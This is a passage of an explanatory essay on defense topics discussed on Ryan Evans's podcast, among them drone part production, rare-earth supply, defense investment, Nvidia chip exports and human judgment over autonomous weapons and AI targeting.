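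By October 2026, when Mingus's year was up, the news was still about components, as in Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*. The name SkyFoundry is still in use, but the Army has largely given up the plan's unusual idea, a government plant that builds complete drones in huge numbers. Making motors for everyone may well be a better use of a depot, because it relieves a shortage that private manufacturers share and answers much of Schadlow's objection. The Pentagon is also paying for private capacity. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* describes conditional backing for the drone company PDW to make more components.

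Motors need magnets, which require rare-earth metals, and China's position in the rare-earth trade gives it great power over manufacturers elsewhere. Evans discussed the supply of such materials with Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's industrial policy official, at the Altana event. According to the episode description, the topics included critical minerals, weak points in supply chains and "the unsexy realities of implementation," and Cadenazzi "is also looking for your ideas."

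Vulcan Elements will supply magnets for SkyFoundry's motors under a later contract, according to Demarest (2026), in *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push*. The company has a $620 million Pentagon loan and is building a very large plant in North Carolina. Two House committees have questioned it since ProPublica reported that the White House intervened to make the loan possible. Vulcan says it didn't ask its investors to help. Even if the loan was entirely proper, the case shows that the government now has to go as far down the supply chain as magnets to get a $100 drone.

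The Army doesn't seem to know where all its suppliers' weak points are. It plans to stress-test those suppliers in early 2027, in what the acting Army secretary called a "manufacturing rodeo" (Lawrence, 2026, *Telle says Army will ‘find the weak links’*). Gen. CQ Brown was more impatient when Evans interviewed him in November 2025, after Brown's dismissal as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He argued that the playbook for rebuilding defense production already exists and that only concerted action is missing.

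### From too little money to too much

In November 2022, in one of Evans's early interviews with investors, Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital explained why national security companies attracted him, what he looks for in founders, and why he considers anger an important driver of innovation, according to the description on Play Podcasts. In June 2023 Dan Gwak of Point72 and James Parker of Leonid discussed the two main ways to raise money. A venture investor buys part of a company and needs it to grow enormously, while a lender only needs it to repay on time, so debt suits a firm that has a contract but is still waiting for the government's payment. Later that year Evans interviewed Raj Shah of Shield Capital, a former F-16 pilot who had worked at the Pentagon's innovation unit in Silicon Valley.

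In April 2023 Evans also spoke with Brose and Dave McCormick, who had just written a book on American renewal. The show's page on the podcast host Libsyn describes them as "two old friends" and gives the topic as "innovation and smart policies," with none of the suspicion of the 2026 rant. Brose is an Anduril executive, and another Anduril executive appeared on the later missile panel, so its listeners would have reason to want to know about the friendship, though it doesn't prove that Evans went easy on the company.

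By October 2025 the worry had reversed. Sherman Williams, co-founder of AIN Ventures, discussed with Evans inflated valuations, "the dangers of easy capital" and the risk of betting on defense budgets that may not last. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. Anduril raised $5 billion at a reported valuation of $61 billion, according to The Merge, a defense newsletter and podcast. If that figure includes the new money, the investors got about 8 percent of the company, and it must be worth $122 billion for them to double their investment. Anduril may reach that value, but a smaller company with a similarly optimistic valuation has to win large contracts quickly or raise more money at a lower valuation.

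Those contracts can bring in less money than announced. In September 2026 the Pentagon and the Army announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars, but they had committed only $50 million, less than one percent of the total. The rest depended on Congress (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*). An investor who counts the full amount as future revenue is making the bet on budgets that Williams and Evans discussed.

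### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Evans's episode of August 14, 2025, was about whether Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, should sell them to China, rather than whether its products work. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker version of its best chips, to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Evans interviewed Brad Carson, a former congressman and defense official who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Liza Tobin, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, but no one from Nvidia. According to the show's Libsyn page, they discussed "whether NVIDIA's justifications hold water."

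Nvidia had a serious argument for selling AI chips to China. Chinese developers will buy chips from someone, and if Nvidia can't sell to them, their money will help Huawei build a competitor. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips also tend to keep using them, so sales keep China dependent on an American supplier and pay for American research. The H20 was well behind the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere.

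Opponents answer that the H20 is still very good at running finished AI models, and that China's military and intelligence services could benefit from any increase in the country's computing power. The case for an export ban depends heavily on how many good chips Huawei can make. A ban mostly gives Huawei more customers if it can supply the whole Chinese market, but otherwise each H20 sold there adds computing power that China would lack. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars if sales were allowed, so its estimate of Huawei's capacity is worth checking against someone else's.

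The U.S. government has since gone further than the decision Evans's guests discussed. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for these sales case by case.

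## Where human judgment stays

Even when the Army has enough working drones, someone still has to decide how to use them. Evans's interviews touch on three such decisions: what information means, what a force should do next, and whether to kill someone. The episode descriptions cover new equipment much more than who makes these decisions, so this section also draws on official policy and the guests' statements elsewhere.

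### The AI commission in 2021

Evans took up the subject on May 12, 2021, in *Oh My, AI* (Schmidt, Work and Evans, 2021). His guests were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. They came on the show to discuss their work leading the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it on AI and defense. According to the episode description, they cover "a huge range of questions," including when Evans could replace his editors with an algorithm. The description doesn't mention weapons.

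The commission's final report, from March 2021, recommended a technology competitiveness council in the White House, and it also covers weapons. What follows is the report's position and not a record of what the two men told Evans. The commission concluded that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if engineers have designed and tested them properly and a human commander or operator has authorized their use. It opposed a global ban, partly because nobody could verify one and it expected Russia and China to ignore their promises. On nuclear weapons it was much stricter. It wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize their use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. (Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision.)

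Both positions depend on human authorization. A president who authorizes a nuclear strike approves a particular attack, but an officer may authorize an autonomous weapon long before it finds a target and may never see that target.

### Interpreting information

Intelligence analysts interpret photographs and radar tracks, and many later decisions depend on their interpretations. On November 6, 2025, Evans discussed open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, with Ryan Curran of ZeroFox, Scott Petry of Authentic8 and Tucker Moore of Booz Allen. According to the description on Play Podcasts, they talked about how practitioners "manage attribution, collect at scale, preserve provenance," and keep human judgment "at the center of the process."

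Managing attribution means controlling what a website's owner can learn about a visitor, so that a militia doesn't notice a government analyst reading its page. Provenance, the record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since, matters a great deal for human judgment. Suppose software collects 50,000 posts about a port and flags a photograph of a missile launcher on the dock. To work out whether the picture is from this week or from three years ago, an analyst needs the original post, its date and the account behind it. An analyst who gets only a one-line summary about a launcher is still at the center of the process but can't tell how old the picture is.

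Companies that sell these tools also have a commercial reason to like the phrase, because it leaves the blame for a wrong conclusion with the customer's analyst.

A week before the panel, Evans released an interview with Rep. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee. According to Podfriend's description, one subject was the American strikes on suspected drug boats. The description doesn't connect the strikes with AI, but they show how much can depend on interpretation, since a crew can hit a boat exactly as planned and still kill the wrong people if an analyst misread who was on board.

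### Commanding forces

A commander has to choose a course of action before the information is complete, and then answer for it. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army War College, have run many wargames with AI in the planning staff. They found it very good at what they call the science of control, which includes processing data and speeding up staff work, but not at the art of command. They also warned that machines can rush people into decisions with disastrous results. Wargames are a limited test, and AI models have improved so quickly that a finding about what they can't do may not last. The warning about haste should last longer, because better models will produce plans faster.

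Education might help preserve human judgment. In August 2025, Evans spoke with Vice Adm. Peter Garvin, president of the National Defense University, which teaches senior officers. According to the episode description, the interview includes a "frank assessment" of how military education must change. The description singles out AI among the new technologies but includes none of Garvin's proposals. Any such school faces a hard problem because an officer can learn to operate a planning tool in an afternoon, but learning to notice a bad assumption in its plan probably takes years of planning without it. If junior staff leave that work to software, the next generation of commanders will have had less practice.

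In an interview from June 25, 2025, Gen. Jim Rainey discussed how new technology will change the way soldiers fight. At the time, he led Army Futures Command, which was developing units that combine soldiers with robots. These units would send a robot ahead so that it, rather than a soldier, makes first contact with the enemy. This keeps a soldier out of danger, and the commander can still choose whether to attack. The interview's description doesn't cover how Rainey would divide decisions between soldiers and robots.

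Evans returned to the subject of command on November 4, 2026, in *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026), recorded at an event that the drone maker AeroVironment sponsored. Lt. Gen. Matthew McFarlane and Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis are two of the architects of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's effort to replace many separate command systems with software that uses shared data. The episode description calls the effort a "revolution" in how the Army makes decisions and coordinates forces.

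Shared data can let a sergeant see the whole battle and act without waiting for orders, but it may also tempt a general to take over. Gen. Frank Donovan, another of Evans's guests, described that temptation from experience in Defense One's *Q&A with SOUTHCOM commander Gen. Frank Donovan* (2026). For more than two decades, he said, American commanders had constant surveillance and reliable radios, and he could talk directly to the lead squad and tell it to hurry. He expects to lose that contact against an enemy who jams communications. He wants sergeants and corporals to practice with autonomous systems, make mistakes in training, and then decide for themselves in combat.

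Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has a different worry about speed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he discussed a possible "flash war," in which two sides' machines react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can control it. Even if every machine worked as instructed, the result could be a war that neither government chose. Delegating decisions to a good sergeant wouldn't prevent this, because the sergeant would also react too slowly.

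### Using lethal force

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or, despite a common belief, require a person to approve each attack.

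How much human judgment is appropriate depends on the weapon and where it operates. A ship's automatic gun has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the crew decides when to switch it on, not whether to fire each burst. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most other autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

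Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 version, joined Evans and two other analysts for *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?* (Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2026) on October 29, 2026. This is probably the appearance that Perry World House listed without an interviewer's name. The panel discussed whether drones and AI amount to a revolution in warfare, and the description doesn't mention the directive. (War on the Rocks credits the episode's illustration to ChatGPT, so it has at least started on the artists.)

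Donovan is the guest whose job bears most directly on lethal autonomy, and Evans has interviewed him twice. Evans first interviewed him in May 2025 at SOF Week, a special operations conference in Tampa, when Donovan was vice commander of Special Operations Command. The War on the Rocks description covers data, AI and competition between great powers, and includes Donovan's phrase "from the seabed to low earth orbit." Donovan then ran the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that matches commanders' needs with drones that companies can supply quickly. After about nine months, he took over U.S. Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), which is responsible for operations in Central America, South America and the Caribbean.

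In April 2026 Donovan ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command within SOUTHCOM. According to SOUTHCOM's press release (2026), the command will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed systems against threats in the region, work with allied forces to disrupt drug cartels, and respond to natural disasters. The release doesn't cover who may authorize force.

Evans's second interview, *What Does SOUTHCOM’s New Autonomous Warfare Command Herald?* (Donovan and Evans, 2026), which NODA sponsored, came out three weeks later. According to its description, Donovan explained how he wants to connect drones to larger aims and give his command "new ways to see, decide, and act." The description doesn't specify how much machines would decide.

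He was much more specific with Defense One that same month. He said most of the systems SOUTHCOM is considering are for surveillance over jungle and thousands of miles of sea. He wants a shared data network that soldiers and partner forces can reach from a phone, so they can use whatever drone arrives, regardless of who made it. At SOUTHCOM, then, machines would mainly search and track, and people would interpret the results.

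Donovan takes a more radical view of armed drones and would like to move away from FPV drones steered by pilots. When he suggests this, people ask him about civilian casualties and the final decision to strike or call off the attack. He says they should think differently, because "the approval to launch the system, or even put it in place, is lethal." He also says that nothing is truly autonomous and "there's always someone involved."

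Human involvement alone doesn't settle much, since someone is involved in laying a landmine too. The important difference is how long before the strike a person made the last decision.

| Weapon | Last human decision | Age of that decision at impact |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | The pilot steers into the target | About a second |
| Drone with an operator-chosen target, such as the Switchblade | The operator confirms the target | Seconds |
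| Drone that searches an area and picks its own target | Someone approves the launch | Minutes or hours |
| Armed device that waits in place | Someone approves putting it there | Days or longer |

Donovan's proposal would move some attacks from the top of this table toward the bottom. The person who approves a launch may have more time to think than an FPV pilot does, but can't know what will happen afterward. During a half-hour search at sea, a fishing boat moving at ten knots can travel five nautical miles and enter an area that was empty at launch. This matters less when the target is a warship, which few civilian objects resemble, than when it is a smuggler's boat, which can look very much like a fisherman's.

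The idea of a dedicated command has spread beyond Donovan's region. On April 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare, according to Inside Government Contracts. The Pentagon also requested about $54 billion for Donovan's old office, which previously received about $226 million. By October the country had a U.S. Autonomy Command, the subject of Aviation Week's *We Happy Band Of Robots*.

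### Approval in name only

A person can hold the formal power to approve an attack and still lack the time or information to judge it. Critics made the point about time at a Washington hearing in September 2026, as reported by Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Maven figures in Steckler's paper make their concern concrete. If the military processes 5,000 targets a day, one officer who reviewed them all without sleeping would have 17 seconds for each. To give every target ten minutes, the military would need 35 reviewers at work around the clock. It can afford 35 officers, but only if commanders accept that the reviewers, and not the software, set the pace. (Processing a target also isn't the same as approving a strike on it, so the real number of decisions may be lower.)

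More time doesn't help a reviewer whose information is wrong. During the war with Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which U.S. officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). If the officials are right about the intelligence, a careful reviewer with the same information could have approved the same strike.

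People also make such mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026) opens *We Shot the Wrong People*, an argument for human judgment, with a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when his Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. The fair comparison for AI is with exhausted soldiers like these, not an ideal officer with a clear picture and plenty of time.

Official policy addresses this in Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that they can readily understand. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions. That last rule is a good answer to the fishing boat problem, because a shorter search in a smaller area leaves less time for things to change. Donovan's answer is training and trust, which he said must start with commanders at his level.

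Both replies depend on preparation that the military has trouble providing. Donovan himself said American training ranges don't let troops use these systems at anything like their full capability. At one base, flying a drone across a civilian road requires special approval. The Pentagon also ordered the deep cuts to its testing office in 2025, two years after it rewrote a directive that relies on testing.

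The directive also has a larger gap. It governs weapons, and software that recommends targets to a person is not a weapon under its definitions. An autonomous drone therefore generally needs senior review, but a tool that sends thousands of recommendations to hurried officers does not, even though it may influence many more deaths.

In June 2026, Sen. Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Clear responsibility gives an officer a strong reason to refuse a doubtful strike, but it doesn't give the officer more time or a newer photograph. The military could check whether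 reviewers have enough time and recent evidence by recording how long each review takes, what evidence the officer opened, and how often officers refuse a strike.
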